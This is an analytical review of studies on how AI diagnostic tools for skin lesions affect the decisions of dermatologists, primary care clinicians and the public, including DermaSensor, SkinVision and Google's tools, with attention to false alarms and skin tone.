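Later reader studies have measured management decisions but have seldom given different errors different weights. In the 2024 study *Clinical Utility of a Digital Dermoscopy Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Device*, 36 American dermatologists assessed 25 malignant and 25 benign lesions before and after seeing a device's output. The output raised both the sensitivity and the specificity of their management decisions, which is an improvement under any sensible reward table. But because half of the lesions were malignant, the result does not show how many needless biopsies the device would cause in ordinary practice.

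Developers have also used reinforcement learning to make diagnoses more accurate and consistent, rather than to apply a balance of harms agreed with doctors or patients. *Skin-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes out its reasoning before it names a disease. Training rewards the model for diagnosing correctly, judging correctly whether the lesion is malignant, and answering in the required format.

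Newer classifiers still differ widely in the errors they make. *MDSkin-Net* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 52.1% and a specificity of 94.8% at the default cutoff of 50%, so the program misses nearly half the cancers unless the user lowers the cutoff. *MedJev* (2026) describes a model with the opposite tendency. On what is evidently the test set that Barata and colleagues used, it recognised 146 of 171 melanomas, ten more than their reward-trained model, but it also called 25% of the nevi melanomas. It recognised only 71 of 93 basal cell carcinomas, ten fewer than their model.

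MedJev's developers regard this as the right kind of error for screening, but whether it is depends on how common melanoma is. At the same rates, among 990 nevi and 10 melanomas, the model would flag about 248 nevi and find eight or nine melanomas, or about 29 false alarms for each melanoma found. Under the invented reward table, excising a melanoma instead of leaving it alone gains 40 points and excising a nevus loses 3, so excising the flagged lesions raises the total reward only if there are no more than about 13 false alarms per melanoma. A clinic with those values would do better to leave all 1,000 lesions alone than to excise everything the model flagged.

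## Reader studies with primary care physicians and nurse practitioners

Primary care physicians and nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who diagnose and treat patients) see most skin complaints first, including rashes and infections as well as tumours, and usually decide whether the patient should see a dermatologist. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence for Skin Disease Diagnosis in Primary Care* (2024), a systematic review, reports that skin problems account for about 20% of visits to general practitioners and that the diagnostic accuracy of non-dermatologists ranges from 24% to 70%. In Catalonia, about 7.6% of the population consults primary care about a skin lesion each year, and those visits produce 35% of referrals to dermatology, according to *Exploring the potential of artificial intelligence in improving skin lesion diagnosis* (2023).

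Generalists have more room to improve than dermatologists, but a tool that covers their work has to choose among far more than seven diagnoses.

### Google's experiment with 40 clinicians

Jain and colleagues at Google published the best-known of these studies in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021. Twenty primary care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners, with an average of 11 and 13 years' experience respectively, diagnosed 1,047 past cases that clinics had sent to dermatologists for remote assessment. The cases covered 120 skin conditions, and an AI tool ranked the conditions that might explain each case. A later paper, *Race- and Ethnicity-Stratified Analysis of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool*, analysed the same readings by patients' race and ethnicity.

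Each clinician read each case only once, and the tool's suggestions were shown at random. Memory or a second look therefore could not have helped, but averaging the results hides any harm from wrong suggestions.

The reference standard for each case was the opinion of three dermatologists from a pool of 12. Few patients with eczema or ringworm have a biopsy, so a panel is probably the best standard available for most of the 120 conditions, but the results measure agreement with dermatologists rather than strict accuracy.

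| Readers | Agreement alone | Agreement with the tool | Gain by race or ethnicity | Spread alone | Spread with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care physicians | 48% | 58% | 8 to 12 points | 5.3 points | 6.6 points |
| 20 nurse practitioners | 46% | 58% | 8 to 15 points | 5.2 points | 6.0 points |

The tool's first-choice diagnosis matched the panel's in 63% of cases, so using it closed about two-thirds of the gap between each group and the tool. Nurse practitioners agreed with the panel slightly less often than physicians before using the tool, and as often as physicians when using it.

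The spread in the table is the difference between the patient groups with the highest and lowest agreement. It widened by about one percentage point with the tool, which is too little to show that the tool increased inequality. Some spread is expected even without real differences between groups, because each group's figure is uncertain. Clinicians did best on average with Black patients, but the differences between groups were small and the groups' confidence intervals overlapped. The tool by itself agreed with the panel in 67% of cases for both Black and White patients, and in 59% to 62% for the other groups.

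These results are reassuring, but race is only a rough guide to skin colour, which affects how a rash looks.

### Light and dark skin

Groh and colleagues measured skin tone directly in their 2024 experiment, which also tested the effect of wrong suggestions. They recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians from 39 countries, and analysed the results of the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians who passed an attention check and diagnosed at least ten images. The 364 images were spread almost evenly across the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from skin that always burns and never tans (type I) to skin that never burns (type VI). They counted types V and VI as dark.

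The weaker of the experiment's two systems raised the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by nine percentage points for both dermatologists and primary care physicians. The gains were larger, especially for primary care physicians, when the researchers counted a correct diagnosis anywhere on a physician's list of up to three. On the eight main diseases, the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis rose from 37% to 60% for dermatologists and from 17% to 47% for primary care physicians. The list could be one diagnosis longer after the system's suggestion, but this made little difference. If the suggestion replaced the third diagnosis instead, the final shares were 59% and 46%.

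Generalists thus often added the right disease to their list of possible diagnoses without ranking it first, as the primary care physicians did in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. That may be enough to prompt a test or a referral, but not to choose the right treatment. With the stronger system, the generalists' leading diagnoses were four percentage points more accurate than those of dermatologists working alone, but with the weaker one they were five points less accurate.

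Without AI help, physicians of all kinds were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Because generalists' accuracy was low to begin with, this was a 22% relative drop for them, compared with 10% for dermatologists. Generalists who saw mostly or only white patients did seven points worse on dark skin, while dermatologists' accuracy showed no significant link with the diversity of their patients.

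The weaker system widened the generalists' gap between light and dark skin by a further five points, but it did not significantly widen the dermatologists' gap. The generalists still improved on dark skin. If about two-thirds of the images showed light skin, their average gain of nine points and the five-point widening imply gains of roughly 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark.

The classifier was about equally accurate for every skin type, so poor performance on dark skin was not the cause. Groh and colleagues propose that the classifier's suggestions make generalists consider diseases they can't rule out, and that generalists know less about what to rule out on dark skin. Lyme disease, for example, typically causes a red or pink ring on light skin, but the ring may look brown, black or purple on darker skin. The researchers did not test this explanation, although the result for generalists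 with mostly white patients fits it. A developer who checked only the classifier's accuracy by skin type would have judged it fair and missed its effect on users.

This finding seems to conflict with Google's, where the spread barely changed. One reason may be that Groh and colleagues chose their eight main diseases partly because three dermatologists had named them as the most likely to reveal differences between skin tones. The 120 conditions in the Google cases presumably included many that look similar on any skin. The Google analysis also grouped patients by race, which would make an effect of skin tone harder to detect. Both results could be right, in which case the average difference across all the skin disease in a practice would be smaller than five points.

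Referrals did not clearly make up for the difference in diagnosis. Primary care physicians wanted a dermatologist's opinion in 28% of cases, and 4.4 percentage points more often for dark skin than for light. But for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer that can look like a rash, both groups asked for a biopsy less often when the skin was dark. Physicians made these choices before they saw the AI's suggestion, so the experiment did not test how AI advice would change them.

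### Lists of five diagnoses

Later studies have mostly offered generalists several possible diagnoses. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports an experiment on 128 skin conditions in which 37 readers made diagnoses with and without help from the PanDerm model. The 17 readers classed as generalists were eight GPs, seven junior doctors who had not begun specialist training, a nurse and a clinical trial assistant. Across all 37 readers, the right diagnosis was among the first three in 54% of cases without PanDerm's help and 63.4% with it.

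Legit.Health, a company in Bilbao, ran three reader studies of its own software in the summer and autumn of 2024. In each study, doctors made a diagnosis from a photograph and the patient's history, saw the software's five most likely diagnoses with a confidence figure for each, and then kept or changed their answer. Two were small pilots. EMA's *Non-Invasive Prospective Pilot in a Live Environment* (2025), an entry in the European Medicines Agency's study catalogue, describes one with nine primary care physicians. EMA's *Non-invasive prospective Pilot in a Live Environment* (2026) describes the other, with ten primary care physicians and six dermatologists. Despite the phrase "live environment" in both titles, the doctors worked on a website with stored images. The third study was larger and focused on a rare disease. The table shows the results for primary care doctors only.

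| Study | Doctors | Images | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the list | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller pilot | 9 | 30 | 73.0% | 82.2% | 9.3 points |
| Larger pilot | 10 | 29 | 62.9% | 89.9% | 27.0 points |
| Rare-disease study | 11 | 100 | 44.3% | 62.1% | 17.7 points |

The two pilots had the same design, the same software company and similar doctors, yet one gain is almost three times the other. With about 30 images, a result depends heavily on which images the researchers choose. Four of the 16 doctors in the larger pilot dropped out partway, one after a single image. The images came from public atlases and the company's earlier research, so the software may have been trained on some of them, which would inflate the gain.

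The smaller pilot aimed to improve accuracy by at least 10%, a target that the 9.3-point gain meets only as a relative increase (12.7%). Accuracy rose for every condition except basal cell carcinoma. The pilot also aimed to reduce referrals by 15%. After seeing the list, the doctors judged that 48.9% of cases did not need a referral, but EMA gives no figure for their judgment before they saw it, so nobody can tell whether referrals fell. The same applies to the 58.1% in the larger pilot.

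The company sponsored both pilots. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations, the company submitted the smaller one for registration in February 2026, 17 months after the last doctor had finished. Syfrah's record of the larger pilot gives the same date. Registration protects against selective reporting only if it happens before researchers see the results.

The third and most informative study, *Enhanced Diagnosis of Generalized Pustular Psoriasis With the Legit.Health Device* (Medela, Hernández Montilla and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 primary care practitioners and four dermatologists on 100 images of 15 conditions that look alike. The target disease, generalised pustular psoriasis, is rare, can be fatal and is often mistaken for an infection. The primary care practitioners recognised it in 20.2% of cases on their own and 44.4% with the software's list of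 possible diagnoses. Of their 1,015 answers across all 15 conditions, they corrected 199 and changed 19 from right to wrong. The software's first choice was right for 76 of the 100 images and its list included the right diagnosis for 89, but the practitioners' final accuracy was only 62.1%.

Medela and colleagues report that dermatologists changed 87% of their answers and primary care practitioners 67%, though primary care practitioners usually change more. These figures can't be shares of answers changed, because 56% of the dermatologists' answers were right both before and after they saw the list of diagnoses. They fit the other results if they are the shares of answers kept. If so, the primary care practitioners changed about a third of their answers and the dermatologists 13%. All the readers together changed 33% of their answers when the right diagnosis headed the list and 13% when it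 was missing, so they were somewhat selective about when to change.

The study's other conclusion, that doctors ignored the software's confidence, still holds after this correction. They changed their answers no more often when its confidence was very high than when it was not. But the evidence is weak, because the software's first choice had a confidence below 60% for only 14 of the 100 images, and the images with high confidence were probably easy for the doctors too.

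### DermaSensor and the decision to refer

DermaSensor, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised for primary care in January 2024, uses elastic scattering spectroscopy rather than a camera. A probe touches the lesion, sends in white light and records how the tissue scatters it at different wavelengths. A classifier then returns either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", with a score from 1 to 10 for the second, but no diagnosis. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008*, limits the device to physicians who are not dermatologists, patients aged 40 and over, and lesions that the physician already finds suspicious.

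The company's main study tested the device by itself. At 22 primary care sites in the United States and Australia, 30 physicians scanned and biopsied 1,579 suspicious lesions from 1,005 patients without seeing the device's results. The 224 high-risk lesions were melanomas, severely atypical moles, basal cell carcinomas and squamous cell carcinomas (another common skin cancer). The device flagged 95.5% of these, compared with 83.0% for the physicians, but its specificity was only 20.7%, compared with 54.2% for the physicians. It missed four of the 176 basal and squamous cell carcinomas and five of the 29 melanomas.

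In *Comment on “Use of an elastic-scattering spectroscopy and artificial intelligence device”*, Lee and Tung (2024) criticised the device's low specificity and noted that the published article on the device did not describe its training data. The FDA summary does describe the data. It also shows that the developers saw a specificity of 20.6% on physician-biopsied lesions while tuning the algorithm, and knowingly accepted it so that the device would miss few cancers.

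Because the threshold is so low, a positive result adds little information. In the main study, 14.2% of all lesions were high-risk, compared with 16.6% of those marked "Investigate Further". A negative result is more useful because it left a 3.4% chance of malignancy, according to DermaSensor's own summary. The scores are more informative than the "Investigate Further" or "Monitor" result. Of lesions with a score of 10, 61% were high-risk, compared with 3.3% of those with a score of 2, which was no higher than the share among lesions marked "Monitor".

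The scores help show how much of the device's advantage comes from better distinguishing cancers from benign lesions and how much comes from its low threshold. If scores of 1 and 2 counted as negative, the device's sensitivity would be 86.6% and its specificity 49.9%. If a score of 3 also counted as negative, they would be 79.9% and 61.8%. Interpolation between these points gives the device a specificity of about 56% at the physicians' sensitivity of 83%, practically the same as their 54%. The device did better than the physicians at very high sensitivity, where the FDA estimated their specificity at 9.0%. Physicians could therefore also find more cancers by referring more patients, but with more false alarms than the device.

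The company then ran three reader studies in which primary care physicians looked at pictures of lesions and chose "Refer" or "Do not refer", with and without the device's result. About half the lesions in each study were malignant.

| Lesions in the study | Physicians | Cancers referred | Benign lesions not referred | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three cancers | 108 | 82.0% → 91.4% | 44.2% → 32.4% | 63.1% → 61.9% |
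| Mostly pigmented | 77 | 80.5% → 86.3% | 45.7% → 35.1% | 63.1% → 60.7% |
| Suspected melanoma | 118 | 73.7% → 81.8% | 44.2% → 38.6% | 59.0% → 60.2% |

With the device, physicians in all three studies referred more cancers but also more benign lesions. Their balanced accuracy, calculated here from the other two columns, hardly changed. The FDA concluded that overall accuracy had improved because the area under the curve rose in each study (from 0.708 to 0.762 in the first). Both results can be right because physicians using the device ranked lesions by risk somewhat better, but their decisions changed mainly because they became more willing to refer.

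DermaSensor (2026) says in its marketing that the device cut primary care physicians' missed referrals by 30% to 52%. That matches the table, where the share of cancers not referred fell from 18.0% to 8.6% in the first study, but the figure leaves out needless referrals. The FDA summary reports that physicians in the second study corrected 248 missed referrals and introduced 49 new ones, but those counts also cover only cancers.

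In the reader studies, roughly one more benign lesion was wrongly referred for each extra cancer found. The ratio would be worse in a clinic, where cancers are rarer. If physicians assessed 1,000 suspicious lesions, of which 142 were cancers, as in the main study, and responded to the device as they did in the first reader study, they would miss 12 cancers instead of 26 and refer 580 benign lesions instead of 479. That is between seven and eight extra needless referrals for each additional cancer found. The same calculation gives about 11 for the second study and 4 for the third. A needless referral is less harmful than a needless excision, so many health systems would accept these ratios, provided that the longer queue does not delay patients who need to be seen quickly.

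The "Monitor" (negative) result is also hard to reproduce. In a separate test on 64 lesions, repeat scans gave the same result only 46% of the time for negative results (95% confidence interval 32% to 60%), compared with about 95% for positive results. A physician who rescans a lesion to check a negative result therefore has about an even chance of getting a positive one.

The FDA also warned that there is less evidence on melanoma in patients with skin types IV to VI, and told physicians to base the referral of suspicious pigmented lesions in these patients primarily on their own clinical concern. Seven of the 1,005 patients in the main study were Black, and the study included 12 melanomas or severely atypical moles in skin of types IV to VI. The device found ten of the 12 and the physicians found eight, which suggests that the device is no worse than physicians on these skin types, but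 12 lesions are too few to establish this. In the second reader study, physicians' sensitivity for melanoma on type IV skin fell from 72.7% to 57.8% with the device, but this result is based on only two lesions. The device is also not for use on the palms or soles or under the nails, where a large share of melanomas in people with dark skin arise.

### What carries over to the clinic

All these experiments used a more varied mix of disease than a generalist sees. That probably exaggerates the average benefit, because generalists already recognise many common conditions. In the study by Medela and colleagues, the five-item list raised primary care practitioners' accuracy on seborrheic keratosis by less than four percentage points, from 92.7%. It raised their accuracy on palmoplantar pustulosis, an uncommon disease of the hands and feet, from 32.6% to 80.4%. Gains like the second would be rare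 in a general practice, though they may matter a good deal to the patients concerned. For two other rare diseases, none of the practitioners gave the right answer with or without the list.

The case mix also affects false alarms, but the direction is harder to predict. Lesions that make a GP curious are less often malignant than lesions that a GP would biopsy, so finding each extra cancer would require more needless referrals, but they are also easier to rule out as benign. When the developers tuned DermaSensor's algorithm, its specificity was 20.6% on lesions that physicians had biopsied and 33.0% on lesions they had selected but not biopsied. The company reports that it also rules out 61% to 77% of the benign lesions that worry patients. *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device* (Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined lesions that worried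 patients in dermatology clinics, because patients are often the first to notice a skin cancer.

Readers also had no patient in front of them. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026) object in an editorial, *Man, Machine, or Both*, that a reader study tests lesions somebody has already selected, cropped and confirmed. The missing patient may matter even more for rashes, since a doctor would normally ask about itching, new medicines and sick relatives, and look at the rest of the skin. Groh and colleagues think the lack of such information helps explain why even dermatologists had the right disease on their lists only 38% of the time. Doctors working without AI presumably do better in the clinic than in these studies, so the gains measured on single images probably overstate how much AI would help in consultations. They may be more realistic for the photographs that patients now send to their doctors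 with a line or two of text.

A generalist's main decision is often whether to refer the patient, and a better diagnosis does not always change it. A physician who changes a diagnosis from eczema to psoriasis may treat the patient without a referral either way, while one who adds lymphoma to the bottom of a list of possible diagnoses may refer at once. Of the studies above, only DermaSensor's compared referral decisions with and without the advice, and its readers knew that their choices would not delay any patient's care or cause harm. A Swedish study in which primary care physicians tried a smartphone app on their own patients comes closer to real referral decisions, and a primary care trial now recruiting should come closer still.

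## Experiments with patients and the public

Patients have to notice a spot or rash and decide to show it to a doctor before a primary care physician can refer them. AI could suggest a name for the problem, advise the patient whether to see a doctor, or sort the photographs that patients send in. In the reader studies by Han and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, members of the public assessed skin images considerably better with AI advice, but the researchers chose the images and participants only had to judge them. At home, people also have to decide what to photograph and whether to act on the answer.

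### Naming a condition

In April 2026 a team at Google published a randomised survey experiment in *JAMA Dermatology* with 2,345 Americans who had looked for information about a skin concern in the previous year. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) reports that each participant assessed about five cases, drawn from 127 patients of a remote dermatology service. Participants saw photographs and a medical history and imagined that the problem was their own.

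Sayres and Liu (2026), in *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*, describe the three groups to which their team randomly assigned participants:

- One group used the tools they already knew, such as web searches.
- Another saw three to seven conditions suggested by an AI model, with textbook images and information on symptoms and treatment.
- The third used the same interface, but the conditions came from a panel of dermatologists. Researchers call this a "Wizard of Oz" design, because people supply what looks like a program's output.

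The table combines their figures with those in Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026). A named condition counted as correct if it matched the panel's list of possible diagnoses. The third row is the second row divided by the first.

| Share of answers | Own search tools | AI suggestions | Dermatologists' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a condition | 41.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
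| Named a right condition | 7.9% | 22.8% | 36.2% |
| Right, among those who named one | 19% | 37% | 59% |
| Chose the right next step | 60.1% | No significant change | About 63% |

The AI's suggestions and the dermatologists' list made people equally willing to name a condition, although the dermatologists' list was much more accurate. Participants evidently responded to having any list and could not tell how good it was. Even with the dermatologists' list, people who named a condition were wrong two times in five, so many had trouble matching the case to the suggestions.

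Knowing the condition's name hardly affected what people decided to do. Without AI, participants named the condition correctly in 8% of cases but chose the right next step, such as home treatment or an urgent appointment, in 60%. Seeing the dermatologists' list raised the second figure by about three points. In 30% of cases, people with the AI's suggestions chose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would have, compared with 27% for the group using their own tools. The difference is small, but choosing too little urgency is the more dangerous error. The AI's suggestions also made people more confident in the names they gave.

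In an interview for HCPLive's *AI Tool Use Betters Understanding of Skincare Issues* (2026), Sayres suggested that predictions must be more precise before they change decisions. That can only be part of the explanation, because a list from dermatologists, which is about as precise as a list can be, still added only three points. Sayres and Liu's other explanation is more convincing, that the tool's text described each condition in general, regardless of the case's severity. Someone who correctly recognises eczema still has to work out whether it is infected.

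The cases were also imaginary, and Lutton notes that the analysis did not account for skin tone. An earlier study by the Google team, published in 2025, involved 110 people with skin concerns of their own, many of whom relied on California's public insurance for people with low incomes. They used a research app in one of four languages and then spoke to a clinician. The app raised the share who could name their condition by 260%, but it remained low. Participants relied heavily on matching their skin to the app's textbook images, so an app with few pictures of dark skin would probably work badly for some of them.

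### Deciding whether to see a doctor

The largest studies of this question concern SkinVision, a Dutch smartphone app. The user photographs a spot, the app checks that the picture is sharp and well lit, and a convolutional network rates the risk that the spot is a cancer or precancer. If the rating is high, the app advises the user to see a doctor. Dermatologists also review photographs remotely and can change the rating.

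In 2019 a Dutch insurer offered 2.2 million adults free use of an app that uses AI to detect skin cancer. Only 0.9% of them completed at least one check, according to *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023). The researchers compared a year of insurance claims from 18,960 users with claims from 56,880 similar people who had not used the app. Users had more claims for skin cancer, but the difference was far larger for harmless moles and other benign growths.

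People who install such an app are probably more worried about their skin than people who don't, and matching on recorded characteristics cannot remove that difference. The study shows its effect among users who received only low-risk ratings. The app never prompted them to see a doctor, yet 3.5% had a claim for a benign lesion, compared with 1.7% of their matched controls.

The same research group therefore ran a randomised trial, SPOT. Between August and December 2021 they invited about 226,000 customers of another insurer, and 19,009 agreed to take part. The researchers assigned 11,473 of them to a year's free access to the app and 7,536 to usual care. They compared the groups as assigned, whether or not people used the app. They reported the results in a preprint, *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT*, and at a European congress on skin cancer in Prague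 in 2026, but apparently have not yet published them in a journal.

| Within one year | Population study: app users | Population study: non-users | Trial: offered the app | Trial: usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18,960 | 56,880 | 11,473 | 7,536 |
| With a skin cancer | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| With a claim for a benign lesion | 5.9% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Average cost of skin care per person | €65 | €43 | €63 | €47 |

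For every 1,000 people offered the app, the trial found about four more with skin cancer and 13 more with a claim for a benign lesion. The increase in benign claims was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the increase in cancers was not (p = 0.10). The 95% confidence interval for cancers runs from about one fewer patient per 1,000 to about nine more.

MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports that people with the app were "no more likely" to be diagnosed with skin cancer, which is too strong. The population study suggested that the app raises diagnoses by about 30%, or roughly seven extra patients per 1,000 in the trial, and the trial's interval includes both that increase and zero. The two studies differ more clearly on benign lesions. In the population study, 3.5 times as many app users as non-users had claims for benign lesions, but in the trial the app group had only 1.5 times as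 many as the control group. Much of the difference in the population study was therefore probably due to worried people choosing the app.

The lead researcher, Marlies Wakkee, breaks down the cancers by type in a slide presentation, *Kunnen we AI inzetten voor het beoordelen van verdachte huidafwijkingen?* (Wakkee, 2025). The app group had 31 people with melanoma and the control group had 24, which is 0.3% of each group after rounding. Squamous cell carcinoma, which is usually curable, accounted for most of the difference in cancers (52 people in the app group and 21 in the control group). The slides also list nine more cancer patients in the control group than the preprint does, which would make the overall difference smaller.

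Finding melanomas earlier would matter more than finding more cancers. The median melanoma was 0.5 mm thick in the app group and 0.65 mm in the control group (p = 0.55), but the trial had only 55 melanoma patients and could have detected only a very large effect. A report by the Dutch public health institute, *Screeningsapp voor de herkenning van huidkanker* (Oosterhoff, Kilic and Coenjaerts, 2025), concludes that there is no evidence yet that such apps catch tumours at an earlier stage.

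The differences between the groups would probably have been larger if everyone in the app group had used the app. Neither the preprint's abstract nor Wakkee's slides give the number who did. If only half did, and the offer had no effect on the rest, the effects among users would be twice as large as the trial's figures, for both cancers and benign lesions.

The control group was also unusual. During the year, 6.7% of the participants had a diagnosis of skin cancer or a precancer, compared with 2.4% of the people who had ignored the invitation. Wakkee told the Prague congress that people in the control group may have gone to their GPs with worrying spots because they knew what the trial was about. Oosterhoff and colleagues suggest instead that the trial mainly attracted people who were already concerned about their skin and might already have had cancer. The comparison with non-participants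 cannot show which explanation is right, and both may be. In either case, many people in the control group would have seen a doctor without the app, so the app could make less difference.

The researchers had expected the app to reduce claims for benign lesions, according to the trial's entry in the Dutch register Onderzoek met Mensen. The trial found that the app increased them.

### Why an accurate app can fail to help

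The table assumes that 1,000 people each check one spot and all follow the app's advice. The first row also assumes that 2% of the spots are cancers, close to the share of trial participants who had a skin cancer diagnosis within a year, and that the app has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 70%. Wakkee's slides report 86.9% and 70.4% from a study at two Dutch hospitals, and SkinVision's own page, *Studie van UZ Gent benadrukt kansen van digitale huidbeoordeling*, reports a sensitivity of 83% from a study in Ghent. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

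| Assumptions | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% cancers, specificity 70% | 17 | 3 | 294 | 5.5% |
| 2% cancers, specificity 90% | 17 | 3 | 98 | 14.8% |
| 20% cancers, specificity 70% | 170 | 30 | 240 | 41.5% |

In the first row, about 17 of every 18 people who receive an alarm don't have cancer, because there are 49 benign spots for every cancer and the app wrongly flags 30% of the benign ones. Even with much higher specificity, six alarms in seven would be false. The same app looks far more useful in the last row, where one spot in five is a cancer.

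Users also check more than one spot. In the population study they averaged 3.4 checks each, and 37% received at least one high-risk rating. Of those, 9.1% had a claim for a cancer or precancer within the year. The claims data omit lesions that GPs treated themselves, so the true share may be somewhat higher. Remote dermatologists had already downgraded a third of the network's high-risk ratings, which presumably spared some users a needless appointment.

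Whether the alarms help depends on what people would have done without them. In the first row, 17 people with cancer and 294 without it go to the doctor. If 12 of the 20 people with cancer and 100 of the others would have gone anyway, the app finds five more cancers and causes 194 more needless visits. If 18 of the 20 would have gone anyway, as might happen in a group as alert as the trial's participants, one fewer cancer is found with the app, because it wrongly reassures some people who would otherwise have gone.

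With these figures, and if everyone follows the advice, the app finds more cancers only when fewer than 85% of people with cancer would have seen a doctor without it. It reduces needless visits only when more than 30% of people with benign spots would have seen a doctor anyway. Few people in the general population see a doctor about any given mole, so offering them the app increases visits, but it should reduce visits among people who have already decided to see a doctor.

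In *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023), a Dutch pilot study, 50 patients who had contacted their GP about a suspicious spot checked it with an AI app before the appointment. The app rated 28 of the 35 benign lesions as low risk and nine of the ten cancers and precancers as high risk. Of the 28 patients whose benign lesions were rated low risk, 15 (54%) said they would cancel the visit because of the rating. The one patient whose precancer the app missed said they would still go.

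In the last row of the table, that 54% cancellation rate would avoid about 300 of the 800 visits for benign lesions. If people with missed cancers cancelled at the same rate, 16 of the 200 cancers would go undiagnosed for the time being. That delay might be tolerable for a precancer or a basal cell carcinoma but not for a melanoma, so the types of cancer missed matter as much as the number. Patients may also not do what they say in a questionnaire, and Wakkee's team is now studying what they actually do.

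The apps' accuracy when people use them on their own is also uncertain. In the pilot, only 22 of the 50 patients managed to use the app without help, and in four cases even the researcher could not get a rating. The 2020 review *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* found nine small studies of such apps, in which clinicians had chosen the lesions and taken the pictures. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (Jahn, Navarini and colleagues, 2022) tested SkinVision on 1,204 pigmented lesions and reported that it flagged too many as possible melanomas. According to the SPOT preprint, four studies that checked the app against biopsies found sensitivities from 57% to 87% and specificities from 27% to 83%. If the app performed at the lower end of those ranges, the results in the first row of the table would be much worse.

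The people who use such apps are also younger than those at highest risk. The average user in the population study was 48 years old, while Oosterhoff and colleagues report that Dutch patients are typically diagnosed with melanoma at about 65, basal cell carcinoma at 71 and squamous cell carcinoma at 77. Even if the app caused the whole difference in cancer claims in the population study, that would be about 180 additional patients with cancer claims among the 2.2 million people invited.

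Smak Gregoor and colleagues reasonably suggest offering the app to high-risk groups, where a larger share of its alarms would be correct, but their data give this little support. Users who had already had a skin cancer or precancer had fewer cancer claims than their matched controls. They may already have been under regular care, which would again leave the app little to add.

### Sorting photographs that patients send in

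A program can also screen patients' photographs and pass on only the suspicious ones to a doctor. Tschandl and colleagues simulated this in 2020 with pictures from an earlier trial of skin self-examination in Queensland. Over three months, 93 people at high risk of skin cancer had taken 1,521 dermoscopic photographs of 596 of their own lesions. The researchers ran their classifier, trained on the HAM10000 dataset, on these photographs and flagged any with a malignancy probability of at least 17%, a cutoff they took from the behaviour of readers in their main experiment. They flagged a lesion if any photograph of it was flagged, and a patient if any of their lesions was.

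| Unit | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 58.7% | 93.3% |
| Lesion | 81.1% | 88.3% |
| Patient | 95.2% | 59.2% |

The classifier's output is the same in all three rows. The figures differ because every extra photograph is another chance to raise the alarm. If the classifier flags each photograph with probability *p*, independently of the others, then for *n* photographs:

**chance of at least one flag = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

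If the results for each photograph were independent, a cancer with a 58.7% chance of being flagged in one photograph would have an 83% chance of being flagged at least once in two photographs and a 93% chance in three. More photographs also raise the chance of a false alarm. Participants took about 16 photographs each, and 16 photographs of benign lesions, each with a 6.7% chance of being flagged, would produce at least one false alarm 67% of the time. In fact, 41% of cancer-free patients were flagged, because photographs of the same lesion resemble one another and tend to receive the same answer.

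The percentages imply that the classifier flagged 30 of 37 malignant lesions and 20 of 21 patients who had one. Some patients with a missed cancer were probably flagged because of another lesion, possibly a harmless one. The doctor could still find the cancer in a full skin examination, but could miss it by looking only at the flagged photograph. The patient-level figure of 95.2% therefore assumes that flagged patients get a full examination.

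Used that way, the filter would have called in about 49 patients and left about 43 at home, one of them with a cancer or precancer. About 41% of the patients called in would have had a cancer or precancer. This is a far higher share than in the first row of the table for app users, mainly because these patients were at high risk. The estimate of sensitivity is imprecise because it is based on 21 patients with a cancer or precancer. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to almost 100%.

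The photographs included no melanomas, and 29 of the 37 malignant lesions were actinic keratoses or very early cancers of the same kind, so the result does not show whether the filter would catch the most dangerous cancers. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that such a filter could lengthen the interval between visits for low-risk patients, but leave open which cutoff would make this safe. In the same study, less experienced readers performed as well as experts when they diagnosed the patients' photographs of pigmented lesions with the classifier's help. A clinic could therefore instead send every photograph to a junior doctor with AI advice, which would save less time than a filter but would mean that a person sees every lesion.

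## Prospective studies in clinics

In a prospective study, researchers assess patients as they arrive at a clinic, before anyone has diagnosed their lesions. Such a study can show whether results from stored images also apply to real patients and, in principle, whether doctors treat them better with AI advice.

### What changes with real patients

Cancer is much more common among the lesions that doctors decide to remove than among all the moles on a person's body. In *Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence* (Menzies, Sinz and colleagues, 2023), 84 of 172 suspicious lesions awaiting excision or biopsy were malignant, compared with 18 of 5,696 pigmented lesions on the bodies of 66 high-risk patients. Few prospective studies include lesions that have not already caught a doctor's attention. Nine of the 11 studies reviewed in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial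 Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) admitted only pigmented, melanocytic or suspicious lesions.

A doctor in a clinic also knows things that no single picture shows. In PROVE-AI, the study of biopsies at a New York cancer centre, Marchetti and colleagues asked dermatologists why they wanted to biopsy each of 603 lesions. For 337, one reason was that the dermatologist had noticed a change in the lesion. For 124, one reason was that the lesion stood out from the patient's other moles, and 45 of these (36%) were melanomas, more than twice the rate among all 603 lesions.

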